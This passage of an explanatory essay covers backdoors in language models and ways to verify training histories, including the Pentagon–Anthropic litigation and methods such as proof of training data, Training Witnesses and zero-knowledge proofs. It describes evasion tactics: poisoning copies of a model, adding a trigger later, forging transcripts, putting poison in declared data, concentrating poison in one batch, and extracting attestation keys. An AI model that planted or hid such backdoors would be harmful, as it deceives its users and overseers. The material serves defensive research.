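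A closed developer can also withdraw a model. SpaceDaily reported that after the Grok incident, xAI reversed the change for everyone and promised to publish its system prompts and monitor the chatbot around the clock. Nobody can do the same for an open-weight model, because thousands of copies may be running on machines the publisher doesn't know about.

Lastly, closed developers can give selected outsiders access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.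 Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements weaken the claim that nobody outside the developer can inspect a closed model. If an assessor can examine both the weights and the training data, a closed model could get better independent scrutiny than an open-weight model such as Kimi, whose developer published only the weights.

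But the developer decides which assessors to let in. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but it chose to invite METR, while banks have to accept their examiners. Redactions also matter more for backdoors than for many other risks. If an assessor reports finding nothing suspicious in the post-training data, a sceptic would want to know what the data contained and how the assessor searched it. Companies are most likely to consider those details confidential, and the sceptic can't repeat the search.

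### Fixed copies and altered copies

An assessor's report also becomes less useful when the model changes. Someone who tested Grok on 13 May 2025 would have learned nothing about the prompt it used on 14 May. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an attacker could put a backdoor in the weights and add its trigger to the system prompt later. The assessor would test the weights without the trigger and find nothing wrong. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly checking that the model in use matches an approved one, but customers would still need proof that the developer had done these checks honestly.

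A downloaded copy of a model stays the same, so everyone tests the same file and the results accumulate. CrowdStrike published its findings on R1 ten months after the model's release, and they applied to every unaltered copy. The drawback is that these copies will keep refusing to help Falun Gong for as long as people use them.

Open weights bring a further risk that a closed service largely avoids, since anyone can alter a copy and pass it on. *PoisonGPT* showed this by altering a model to state a false fact about the moon landing. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more practical attack using "BadSeek", a version of an open model trained in one weekend to insert backdoors into some of the code it writes. The original developer wasn't involved and couldn't have prevented it. Downloading only from the original publisher avoids such copies, but many people want a smaller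 or specialised version made by someone else.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

In 2026 the US government used the possibility of a backdoor as an argument against a closed American developer. Anthropic had agreed to let the Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, use Claude for most purposes but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Department insisted on "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. On 3 March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. In a supporting memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the Department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

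Hegseth relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. Anthropic won in California on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin, in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, found no evidence that the company could interfere with the Department's copy of Claude. Anthropic couldn't access it, alter it, shut it down or see what the Department typed. An update would require a new model, which the Department and its cloud providers would test before approving. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, and that Hegseth had exceeded the law he relied on.

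Her findings deal with what Anthropic could do to Claude after delivery, which is what the government meant by "backdoor access". They don't rule out a hidden behaviour trained in before delivery, which would need no connection to the developer. The tests Lin describes compared Claude's responses to realistic prompts with those of other models and people, and such tests can easily miss a trigger. But the government had offered no evidence of a hidden behaviour, and by its own concession the equal-risk argument applies to every supplier. If all these models are black boxes, that isn't a reason to exclude only one of them.

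The federal appeals court in Washington took a different view of the second law. While the case was pending, its judges asked whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested putting aside the worry about a remote kill switch, because the Department would still have an unpredictable model. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports this exchange and points out that other companies' models are unpredictable too. The government's lawyer said the main issue was trust.

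On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, explains the reasoning in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The law defines a supply-chain risk partly as the risk that someone will "manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that this meant hostile acts, such as sabotage by a foreign power. The majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, for good reasons or bad, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

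Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that Congress wrote the law to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception, while Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. On the majority's reading, she wrote, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Department considers unreasonable becomes a certain manipulator. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* defends the government's side, arguing that a supplier who can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk for the military even without intending sabotage.

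The Institute's point is reasonable, because an army shouldn't depend on a tool that someone else can switch off. But it is a weaker reason to distrust a fixed copy that the supplier can no longer reach. The remaining risk with such a copy comes from the power Anthropic had during training, which every developer has, including those that publish their weights. Neither ruling was based on an examination of Claude's weights or training data, so neither is evidence of whether Claude has a backdoor.

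On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026). The petition was still pending in late November.

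### Who can plant, find and repair a backdoor

The kinds of release differ more in what can be done about a backdoor than in who could plant one. A closed developer that finds a backdoor can replace the model for all its customers at once, but the customers themselves can only stop using it. Users of an open-weight model can train their own copy further, though they can't be sure that this has removed the backdoor. A fully open model allows a more thorough repair. Once someone has identified the poisoned pages, anyone with enough computing power can go back to a checkpoint from before the model saw them and continue training without them. If the pages came early in the run, this could take nearly as much computing power as training the model again.

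| Release | Who can plant a backdoor | Who can detect it | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | People who poison web data or ratings, suppliers, staff, intruders and the owner. Some of them can also change the hosted model or its prompt later. | The developer and the assessors it admits. Customers can test only the answers. | Only the developer, for all customers at once |
| Open-weight | Much the same people before release. Afterwards, anyone who alters a copy and passes it on. | Anyone who can run the model, using the weights but usually not the data | The publisher, in a new version, but it can't recall old copies. Users can retrain their own copies without knowing whether it worked. |
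| Fully open | The same as for open-weight models. Poisoners can also test their pages against any filters that the developer publishes. | Anyone, using the weights, data and checkpoints | Anyone who can find the poison and afford to retrain from an earlier checkpoint. Old copies remain in use. |

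## Checking a training record by replaying parts of it

Repeating the whole training run could show that Hallam & Sons left 300 paprika recipes out of its published data, but it would be expensive. Several research groups have looked for a cheaper check.

In these schemes, the developer is the *prover*, who claims that the data D produced the weights W. The *verifier* checks this claim and should need only a small fraction of the computing used in training. The prover usually hands over a *training transcript*, which consists of the data, their order, the code, the settings and the checkpoints. The verifier can then *replay* part of the training by picking two neighbouring checkpoints, rerunning the training from the earlier one, and seeing whether it leads to the later one.

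### Proof of learning

The idea began as a way to settle ownership disputes. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a company could prove it had trained a stolen model by producing a log of the training, which only the real owner should have. The log contains the weights after every k steps, a list of the examples used in each step, fingerprints of those examples, and the training settings.

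The verifier starts from a logged checkpoint W_t, trains for k steps on the listed examples, and obtains the weights W′_{t+k}. The stretch passes if

‖W′_{t+k} − W_{t+k}‖ ≤ δ

where δ is a small tolerance, because two computers rarely arrive at exactly the same weights. To save computing, the verifier replays only the stretches in which the weights changed most. Honest training moves in small steps, whereas a thief who invents checkpoints usually has to make a large jump somewhere to reach the stolen weights.

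The starting weights need a separate check. Otherwise, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim to have started from very lucky random weights. A statistical test can tell whether weights look randomly initialized. In the experiments, one model failed this test after a single training step, and another failed after seven steps on average. A developer who started from an existing model must also provide that model's log, and so on back to a random start. Under this rule, Cursor would have needed Moonshot's log for Kimi to prove how it trained Composer 2.

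Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that the tolerance and checking only some stretches both allow forged logs to pass. They concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of training.

Even an unbroken proof of learning would not rule out a backdoor. It only has to make forgery cost at least as much as honest training, which is enough to deter a thief. But Hallam has already paid for one training run and might be willing to pay for another to hide 300 recipes.

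### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a stricter standard. In a proof of training data, a prover who reports the true data must pass with probability at least 1 − δ₁. A prover who reports different data must fail with probability at least 1 − δ₂, even after using far more computing power than the original training took. Both δ₁ and δ₂ should be well below one half. Choi and colleagues don't claim to have met this standard, and describe their tests as an opening proposal.

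A transcript must meet two conditions. Its checkpoints must come from training on the reported data, and the prover must not be able to find a second dataset on which honest training would produce the same weights. Without the second condition, a prover could claim that the model started with its final weights and needed no training. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes the absurd result of a successful forgery, in which the same model appears both to have trained on certain examples and not to have.

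**Fixing the order in advance.** A forger can design examples that push the weights in a chosen direction, or reorder existing examples to the same effect. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues take the choice of order away from the prover. The prover computes a cryptographic fingerprint H(d) of each example, writes all the fingerprints one after another, adds a number s_rand, and takes the fingerprint of the result:

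s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ s_rand )

A public random-number generator then turns s into the starting weights and the order of the examples. The prover may choose s_rand, so it can run several experiments on the same data.

Changing one letter in any recipe changes s, which changes the starting weights and the order of all the recipes. A forger who wants to design a recipe that pushes the weights toward a target has to know what the weights will be when that recipe is used, but can't know this until all the recipes are final. The rule also helps against Snoogle, the fictional company that hid a backdoor in the random numbers of its loan model, because Snoogle would have to take its numbers from the public generator.

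**Testing what the model has just seen.** The verifier can easily recompute s, but also has to find out whether the prover followed the resulting order. Language models briefly remember recent examples better than others, the same effect that Kuditipudi and colleagues later used to trace descendants of a model. Choi and colleagues measure it with a memorisation score for an example d at weights W:

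M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out examples) − (loss on d)

The held-out examples come from the end of the shuffled order, and the prover must not train on them. A positive score means the model predicts d better than similar text it wasn't trained on. If the prover trained the model on certain recipes between checkpoints 6 and 7, their scores should jump at checkpoint 7.

The verifier takes a sample of those recipes and counts how many jumped by more than the median for all the training data. If the reported order is false, about half should. If 600 out of 1,000 did, the probability of getting a count that high by luck would be less than one in a billion.

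**Replaying what looks suspicious.** These tests need only the model's loss on some examples, so the verifier can run them on every segment between checkpoints. Replay costs more, and the verifier saves it for segments that look odd and a few random ones. The random ones matter because a prover who added hidden data to every segment would leave none that stood out. If the replay of segment i ends at Ŵ_i instead of the reported W_i, the error is

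e = ‖Ŵ_i − W_i‖ / ½( ‖Ŵ_i − W_{i−1}‖ + ‖W_i − W_{i−1}‖ )

Here, e is the mismatch between the two end points divided by the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved 10 units and the end points are half a unit apart, e is 0.05. The segment passes if e is below a limit that honest replays would nearly always stay below.

The team trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved 18 checkpoints after the start. On average, memorization of each segment of the training data was strongest at the checkpoint immediately after it, and a 1% sample of the data was enough to show this. The team also looked for the same pattern in Pythia models, whose checkpoints and data order are public. The pattern was clearer in the version with 1 billion weights than in the one with 70 million, where it had almost disappeared by the end of training.

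They then forged transcripts in four ways:

- **Gluing** joins the beginning of one run to the end of another, to hide what the second model learned early on. The weights jump at the join, and the later checkpoints show no memory of the data reported before it.
- **Interpolation** replaces that jump with a series of invented checkpoints in between. The loss can look perfectly smooth, but the invented checkpoints don't show the usual memory of the latest data.
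- **Subtraction** means claiming to have used more data than one did. The memorisation scores revealed this even when the prover had skipped only 5% of a segment.
- **Addition** means training on undeclared data as well as the declared data. The memorisation test fails here, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to test.

Hallam's missing recipes are a case of added data, so only replay could expose them. Replay exposed a segment to which the team had added 50% more web text, and another with 5% more text from GitHub, a site for sharing code. But a harmful addition can be much smaller. A segment of this run contained about 490 million tokens, and 5% of that is nearly 60 times as much text as the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to create a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues.

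The new tests take about 1.3% of the compute used in the original training. They require about four loss calculations for each example in a 1% sample, and each calculation takes about a third of the compute needed to train on the example (4 × 1% × ⅓). For a run like Olmo 3's main pretraining, the tests would cost roughly $25,000. These figures exclude replay, which would add another 5.6% for each of the 18 GPT-2 segments replayed.

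Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and so can't yet detect inserted backdoors. It can also miss a backdoor added through a very small change to the weights. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, such as the last stage of Olmo 3's training, because nobody can fingerprint the model's own responses in advance.

A verifier can miss a few hundred extra documents if their effect is smaller than the tolerance or if the verifier never replays the segment that contains them. Later work has tried to solve both problems.

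### Hardware noise

The tolerance has to allow for differences in rounding. Jia and colleagues measured how fast these differences grow by repeatedly training an image classifier with the same starting weights, data order and settings. The copies differed by about 0.1% of the distance between two unrelated models after one step, and by about 96% after the whole run.

A verifier replays short stretches because, by the end of a long run, honest noise has pushed two copies almost as far apart as models that share only their architecture and training data. Jia and colleagues also tried software settings that allow only repeatable operations. These reduced the gap over the whole run to 57% of that distance, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They did not narrow the gap for a larger classifier.

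Matching results between different types of chip is harder still. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, calculate with more digits than they need and then round, which removes most of the tiny differences. Two chips can still give different results when a number is close to a rounding boundary. For example, if one gets 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

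With this method, three types of Nvidia chip produced exactly the same weights in both full training and fine-tuning. The models were small: an image classifier with 23 million weights and a GPT-2 with 117 million.

If the verifier can't get any suitable chips, Choi and colleagues suggest having the prover do more of the computation. The prover reruns a segment the verifier chose and saves checkpoints at shorter intervals. The verifier then picks one of the shorter segments, and they repeat this until the remaining segment is short enough for the verifier to replay.

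If replay is exact, the verifier doesn't have to tolerate small differences in the weights. Even one undeclared recipe should then produce a detectable difference, provided the verifier replays the batch that contains it.

### The odds of a random check

Suppose a verifier replays each training step with a probability of p = 1%, the trainer can't predict which steps, and a replay always exposes undeclared data. If k steps contain such data, the chance of catching at least one of them is

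1 − (1 − p)^k

| Steps with undeclared data | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 250 | 92% |

A verifier can do well by replaying only a small part of the training. If Hallam spread 250 secret documents over 250 steps, a verifier that replayed a random 1% of the training would have a 92% chance of detecting it. Replaying 1.8% would raise that chance to 99%. These figures only illustrate random sampling, and none of these systems guarantees them.

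Hallam could lower the risk of discovery by putting all the documents into one batch. At the average length Souly and colleagues give, 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which would fit into a single batch of the GPT-2 run above. The risk would then be only 1%, and the verifier would have to replay 92% of all steps to raise it to 92%. But a single step might teach the model too little for a lasting backdoor, so Hallam would have to balance the strength of the backdoor against the risk of discovery.

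To choose steps this way after training, a verifier would need the model's complete state before every step, which is impractical for a large model. One solution is to check a step while its state is still in the computer's memory.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma do this with a checking program that runs on the trainer's own machines. Their system, Training Witnesses, produces a record of every step, which they call an update. For each update, the program does the following:

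1. It records a short summary, or sketch, of the weights, along with fingerprints of the optimizer state and the batch of data.
2. After the trainer has run the update, it records the same information about the new weights and optimizer state.
3. It calculates a random-looking number from everything recorded so far, which decides whether to check this update. In the tests, it checked 1% of them.
4. For a check, it goes back to the earlier state, runs the declared training step on the declared batch, and compares the results.
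5. It signs the record with a secret key that it uses only once. The record also contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so nobody can later remove or replace a record without breaking the chain.

The fingerprints are *commitments*, meaning that the trainer can't change the data later without being noticed. The trainer has to commit to a batch before finding out whether the program will check it, so it can't cheat only on the unchecked updates. Hardware noise isn't much of a problem because the replay runs on the same chips with the same compiled code.

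Storing all the weights at every update would take too much space, so the sketch is the fingerprint of several weighted sums of them. Someone who knows only the sum of ten numbers won't notice if a cheat raises one and lowers another by the same amount. With two different sums, the cheat has to change at least three numbers in a coordinated way to go unnoticed. In general, a change that leaves l random weighted sums intact must affect at least l + 1 numbers in the same row of weights.

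The program also limits the size of the code for a training step. Otherwise, a trainer could declare a harmless batch and hide the secret recipes in the code.

The verifier checks the signatures, confirms that each update starts where the previous one ended, and compares the finished model with the sketch and fingerprint in the record. None of this requires rerunning any training, and in the tests it ran on a single processor core. The trainer can also keep its method and data private.

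#### What the record guarantees

Liu and Sharma prove that an honest trainer's record always passes, a property called *completeness*. They also prove *soundness*, which means that a dishonest trainer's chance of passing has an upper limit, which falls with each invalid update.

For a trainer who simply trains on undeclared data, the limit is much like the sampling formula above, because such training changes both the weights and the optimizer state, and a check compares the entire optimizer state. But the theorem must also cover a trainer who changes only the weights, without affecting the sketch. The check then directly compares just one randomly chosen weight, usually one the trainer didn't change.

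Suppose such a change affected 1,000 out of a billion weights. The guaranteed chance of catching it would be 1% times one in a million. Even with 250 such updates, that chance would be only about one in 400,000.

This worst case may be hard to achieve. The team took a model with 100 million weights and tried to change its responses to chosen texts while keeping the sketch the same. The sketch revealed every altered model they report, including those whose changes they had restricted to its theoretical blind spot. This is encouraging, but they tested one way of searching for an attack on one small model.

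In other tests, they added, removed or replaced training sequences. When they changed as much data as earlier studies had needed for poisoning, checking 1% of updates caught the changes almost every time, and detection rates were close to predictions. Choi and colleagues' memorisation test did not reliably detect the additions. However, in all these tests the changes were spread evenly over training, which is the easiest case for random checks.

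Most of the overhead falls on the trainer. Training a model with 2 billion weights on two chips took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. With the same slowdown, Olmo 3's main pretraining would have taken about 53 days instead of 44.5. Nobody has tested the system on anything like Olmo 3's 1,024 chips.

#### What the verifier still has to trust

The checking program runs on a machine that the suspected trainer controls. A cryptographic proof (explained in the next section) could in principle show that the program ran correctly, but this would be slow. The practical version of Training Witnesses instead uses an *obfuscated* program, whose code is so scrambled that people can hardly work out how it operates. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't imitate the program, extract its code or modify it without spoiling the record.

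Everything else depends on this assumption, because a trainer who extracted the signing keys could write any record they liked. To test it, the team asked an AI agent based on Kimi K3 to produce a valid record for a model with undeclared training data. The agent failed after eight hours. Liu and Sharma don't present this as a full security audit, and a company or intelligence service could spend months on the same task.

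A trainer could also try again after an unlucky draw. If 250 updates used undeclared data, about one attempt in 12 would escape every check. The rules therefore allow one attempt per registered run and treat an aborted run as a failure. This may be awkward, because long runs such as Apertus's are often interrupted. A verifier who allowed restarts would need a way to tell a crash from a deliberate stop.

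Finally, the record begins with the starting weights and doesn't show where they came from. This hardly matters if they are random numbers from a public generator. But a company that fine-tunes Kimi could produce a flawless record of its own training and still pass on a backdoor from the original model.

### Proof-of-Training-Steps

*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for a different setting, in which a supervisor, Alice, wants to make sure that an engineer, Bob, isn't planting a backdoor. In this method, Proof-of-Training-Steps, Alice follows the training as it happens. After a step, Bob reports the batch he used and the new weights. Alice repeats the step from the previous weights, but updates only the model's last layers, and compares these with Bob's.

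The software calculates the changes to the weights backwards from the output, so Alice can stop after the last few layers. Her check can be up to three times as fast as Bob's training step. The last layers were also very sensitive to poisoned examples.

The team tested this while fine-tuning four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. Bob reported a clean batch but trained on a partly poisoned one. In three of the models, Alice could detect this from the last layer alone when 10% of the batch was poisoned. In the fourth, a version of Llama, she could detect it only when 50% was poisoned, though checking a few more layers improved detection. The difference was even easier to see when Bob secretly trained for up to three extra steps.

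| | Proof of training data | Training Witnesses | Proof-of-Training-Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the check happens | After training | During training | During training |
| Who replays | The verifier | A program on the trainer's machines | An auditor with identical chips |
| What they replay | Suspicious segments and a few random ones | Random single updates | The last layers, after each step |
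| Reported cost | 1.3% of training, plus replay | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | About 30% of training at best |
| Largest model tested | 1 billion weights | 2 billion weights | 1.5 billion weights |

Alice can catch Bob at once, before he has spent weeks training a model the company will have to throw away. She could also do less work by checking only some steps at random. But she can't cover several steps in one check, because errors build up in the layers she doesn't update. She also needs the same hardware as Bob. The team hasn't tried the method on pretraining or reinforcement learning.

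A poisoning rate of 10% is also very high compared with the tiny share of training tokens that was enough to poison the largest models Souly and colleagues trained. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 10% is a share of a single batch rather than of a whole run. But an engineer could add one bad example to each of many batches, and Seddik and colleagues don't report whether their method would detect that.

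### Poison in the declared data

Alice's check works only because Bob lies about his batch. If he reports the poisoned examples truthfully, she will train on the same examples and get the same weights. The other methods have this limitation too, because a replay checks whether the developer trained the model as declared. If Hallam lists the 300 paprika recipes among its data, the replay will include them and produce exactly the same weights.

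The prankster's cinnamon pages would also pass, even if a verifier replayed every step, because the company declares them as ordinary recipes. Likewise, Liu and Sharma's high detection rates for poisoning apply only to data that the trainer left out of the record.

A dishonest developer who expects a replay therefore has a reason to put the poison in the declared data and make it look harmless. This is harder than hiding it completely, and it leaves evidence that the developer couldn't plausibly disown.

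Once someone has found a poisoned page, Training Witnesses can help trace it to other models, even if their developers never published the training data. The system stores a fingerprint of every fixed-length passage in the data, and an investigator can search these fingerprints for the page. But a fingerprint matches only if the whole passage is worded identically. If a prankster put up a slightly reworded version of the page for each company, the investigator would find no match.

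## Proving how a model was trained without revealing the data

A verifier who replays a stretch of training has to see the data, and Hallam & Sons may consider its recipes a trade secret. In *OVIG* (2026), a committee checks randomly chosen stretches, but the scheme doesn't keep the data private during disputes. Training Witnesses does keep the data private, but only if Hallam can't reverse-engineer the checking program on its own machines.

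Hallam could instead use cryptography or secure hardware to give the bank evidence of how it trained the model, without revealing the recipes or the weights. A closed model could then have a better-verified training history than an open-weight model such as Kimi.

### A proof of one training step

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a prover convince a verifier that it did a computation as stated, without revealing the private inputs. Honest provers must pass, and cheats must almost always fail. The proof must also teach the verifier nothing else. Cryptographers define this last requirement by asking whether someone who knows none of the secrets could write a fake record of the conversation that no efficient test can tell from a real one. If so, the real record can't have revealed the secrets. (The faker has an advantage that a real prover lacks, which is getting to choose the verifier's random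 questions.)

*zkDL* (2023) presented the first such proof for training a deep neural network. In *zkLoRA* (2025), later published as *VeriLoRA* (2026), Liao, Wang and colleagues applied the idea to fine-tuning language models with up to 13 billion weights. They used low-rank adaptation, an efficient method that keeps the original weights fixed, trains two small matrices, and adds their product to the original weights.

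To prove one step of this kind, Hallam would first publish commitments to the weights and the batch of recipes. These commitments must fix the contents and also be *hiding*, meaning nobody can work out the contents from them.

Hallam then writes the step as equations. Most of the work in a training step is multiplying matrices, and each entry of a product C = AB is a sum:

C[i, j] = Σ_k A[i, k] · B[k, j]

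The equations cover the model's predictions, the calculation of how each trainable weight should change, and the change itself. All values are whole numbers that wrap around at a very large prime, because the proof needs exact arithmetic. Exponentials and similar functions don't fit into such equations, so Hallam uses public tables of inputs and their correct outputs, and proves that every input-output pair it used is in a table.

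Next, Hallam has to prove that the sums are right without listing their terms. It uses a method called *sumcheck*. For example, suppose the four terms of a sum are 1, 1, 3 and 6, and Hallam claims that they add up to 11. It numbers the terms with two binary digits, x and y, and finds a formula that produces them:

f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy

1. Hallam adds up f over both values of y and sends the result, g(x) = 2 + 7x. The bank checks that g(0) + g(1) = 2 + 9 = 11.
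2. The bank picks a random number for x, say 5. Hallam must now show that f(5, 0) and f(5, 1) add up to g(5) = 37.
3. Hallam sends h(y) = f(5, y) = 11 + 15y. The bank checks that h(0) + h(1) = 11 + 26 = 37.
4. The bank picks a random number for y, say 4, and calculates h(4) = 71. Hallam uses its commitment to prove that f(5, 4) is also 71.

If the terms didn't add up to 11, Hallam would have to send a false g in the first round. The true g and the false g are different straight lines, which cross at most once, so the bank's random x would almost certainly be a point where they differ. Hallam would then have to lie again in the next round, and the last check would expose the lie. A sum of a billion terms takes only about 30 rounds. This simple version leaks some information about the terms, so zero-knowledge versions hide the intermediate formulas as well.

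The bank doesn't have to take part directly, because Hallam can derive each random number from a fingerprint of everything Hallam has sent so far. This prevents Hallam from choosing convenient numbers. Checking a finished proof took 1.9 to 3.7 seconds in the tests by Liao and colleagues.

Hallam proves a whole run by chaining the steps, so that each proof starts from the commitment to the weights that the previous proof ended with. Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), chains its proofs the same way, and the number of steps doesn't have to be known in advance. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), Akgül, Borg and colleagues combine the proofs of all the steps into a single file of 4 to 6 megabytes, which a verifier can check in less than 0.2 seconds.

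### What the proof costs

Proofs are quick to check but very slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a survey from November (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), reports that proving one low-rank fine-tuning step took two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself, and each step used only one training example. Producing the commitments took another three to nine minutes.

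Their own measurements showed worse results. For a model with 7 billion weights, the proof took 5,000 times as long as the step for a 64-token example and 11,100 times as long for a 2,048-token example.

For a 30-day training run, a factor of 1,000 means about 82 years of proving, and a factor of 11,100 means about 910 years. Hallam could finish sooner by proving many steps at once on more chips, but it would still have to pay for all the computing. Olmo 3's main pretraining cost about $2 million, so the proof would cost between $2 billion and $22 billion. Even this may be too low, because pretraining changes all the weights, and these factors were measured on a method that changes very few.

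Xia and colleagues give several reasons why these proofs need so many computing resources. AI chips are designed for numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The proof also has to account for every intermediate result. Proving one step for a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and fits on one chip only because the software handles the layers one at a time. Chips designed for proofs could help, but only three of the twenty designs in the survey had been tried on a machine-learning model or its equations, and in each case the model was an image-recognition network.

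Hallam could also commit to every step but prove only a random sample. If proving a step takes 1,000 times as much computation as running it, proving 1% of the steps would take ten times as much computation as the training. As with replay, this would have a 92% chance of catching undeclared data spread over 250 steps. Proving only 0.1% of the steps would take about as much computation as the training, but the chance would fall to 22%.

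Another way to save money is to prove less. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls its method a proof of training, but the method proves only how well a finished model scores on texts that an auditor chooses. The developer commits to the weights before seeing the texts, so it can't tune the model to them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, and this time doesn't depend on how long the model was trained. A closed developer could use the method to prove a benchmark score. But the proof gives no evidence about the training data, so Hallam's model would pass unless the auditor happened to ask about paprika in the right way.

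The software that makes and checks proofs must also be correct. One program that Xia and colleagues tested is meant to prove that a model produced a given answer, not how the model was trained. The proof still passed after they changed the model's weights. The mathematics was sound, but this version of the code didn't connect the weights to the claim.

### Letting a chip vouch for the training

Some processors have a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change. Hallam could run an agreed training program there. The chip takes a fingerprint of the program, and the program adds fingerprints of the starting weights, the data and the final weights. The chip then signs them with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer, producing a signed statement called an *attestation*. The bank sends a random number to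 include in the attestation so that Hallam can't reuse an old one.

The bank checks the signature and compares the program's fingerprint with the fingerprint of code it has read, but it never sees the recipes. The chip trains the model at close to its normal speed because it doesn't have to turn every multiplication into a proof.

If the attested program doesn't record every batch, the signature won't show what the model trained on. Akgül and colleagues argue that secure hardware alone can't settle disputes about which data a developer used, and recommend combining it with cryptographic proofs and records of the data.

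The bank also has to trust that the manufacturer designed the chip well and kept its keys safe. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) notes that these environments remain vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or memory traffic. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published one such attack, TEE.fail. With less than $1,000 of equipment, they monitored the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and recovered the keys used to sign attestations. They could then forge attestations, including for Nvidia AI chips running without protection.

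Intel and AMD do not consider physical attacks of this kind something their protections should cover. That may be reasonable for a customer who rents a server in a guarded data centre and worries about other customers, but it is a serious gap when the suspect is the trainer, because the trainer owns the server and can open it.

The closest thing to a demonstration on a large model is a 2026 fine-tuning system by Jin and colleagues, described by Xia and colleagues. It saves intermediate results during fine-tuning and later repeats randomly chosen parts of the computation in trusted hardware. This added 11 to 36% overhead to training. For a model with 14 billion weights, the system stored 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 examples, so a million examples would need roughly 90 to 150 terabytes. No one appears to have published an attested pretraining run of a large language model.

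Other proposals would add hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes an extra processor in a tamper-proof case, which would record how much computing a training run used and the fingerprints of its data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that taps the network cables of an AI cluster, so the two sides don't have to agree on a processor they both trust. This matters between rival countries, since a Chinese inspector has little reason to trust a signature from an American chip, or the reverse.

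### A design for frontier models

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, combine a network tap with zero-knowledge proofs of randomly chosen parts of the training. They cite an estimate by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) that conventional proofs would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000, so a month of training would take 41,000 years. They think their design could reduce the overhead to between 2 and 10%.

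Before training starts, the developer publishes a single fingerprint:

h = H( H(specification) ∘ R(data) ∘ R(W₀) )

The specification describes every operation in a training step, W₀ is the starting weights, and R is the top of a *Merkle tree*. The developer builds the tree by fingerprinting each piece of data, then fingerprinting those fingerprints in groups, and repeating until only one is left. The developer can later prove that a particular recipe is in the dataset by revealing a few fingerprints along the path to the top.

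The checks then work as follows:

1. The auditor picks random examples from the committed data. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the specification.
2. During the real run, the developer commits to six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step. A device belonging to the auditor fingerprints the traffic between machines, which makes it hard to invent a training run that never took place.
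3. The auditor picks a step and part of the model to check. The developer reruns that part from saved weights and gives the results to the proof software as private inputs.
4. The software checks that these results match the earlier commitments, and recalculates a random selection of them.

By default, the software recalculates 4,605 entries of each large matrix. If at least 1% of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰.

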